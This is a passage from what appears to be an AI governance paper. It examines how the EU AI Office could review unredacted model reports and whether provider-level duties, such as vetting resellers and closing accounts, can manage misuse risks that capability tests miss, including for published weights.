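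The AI Office could reduce the conflict between openness and trade secrets. Signatories must give it their Model Reports without redactions, except those required by national security law. They must also include any available reports by external evaluators, as far as existing confidentiality duties allow. The Office could then check a conclusion against evidence that competitors never see. With 36 staff, it would need the evaluators to point out which evidence matters.

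### Whether rules for models can manage these risks

Some critics think the approach starts in the wrong place. *AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) uses the example of a phishing email. The text can look like an ordinary business message, and the harm comes from the link and from who receives it, so a model that sees only the text can't reliably refuse to write it. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh's objection about smaller models in hospitals and payment systems also applies here.

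The estimate for Larch supports the first part of this criticism. A malicious user is 42 times as likely to get useful help through the reseller as through the other route, and no capability test could reveal that difference because the model is the same on both.

But the duties fall on the provider, which controls much more than the model's weights. It chooses the resellers, the terms of their contracts, the settings that clients can use and who gets access without the usual safeguards. In the example, client checks and account closures reduced the expected harm by 91% without any change to the model. A bank that uses Larch could not have arranged these measures at the reseller, and the rules for high-risk AI systems would not have required the criminals to reduce the harm.

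This reply doesn't help with smaller models outside the systemic-risk class, or with faults that models from different companies share. Those need rules for critical infrastructure and for the products themselves. The reply is also weak for published weights, because once people have downloaded a model, its provider can no longer change the access route, vet users or close accounts. The provider therefore has to decide whether the risk is acceptable before it can observe how people use the weights.
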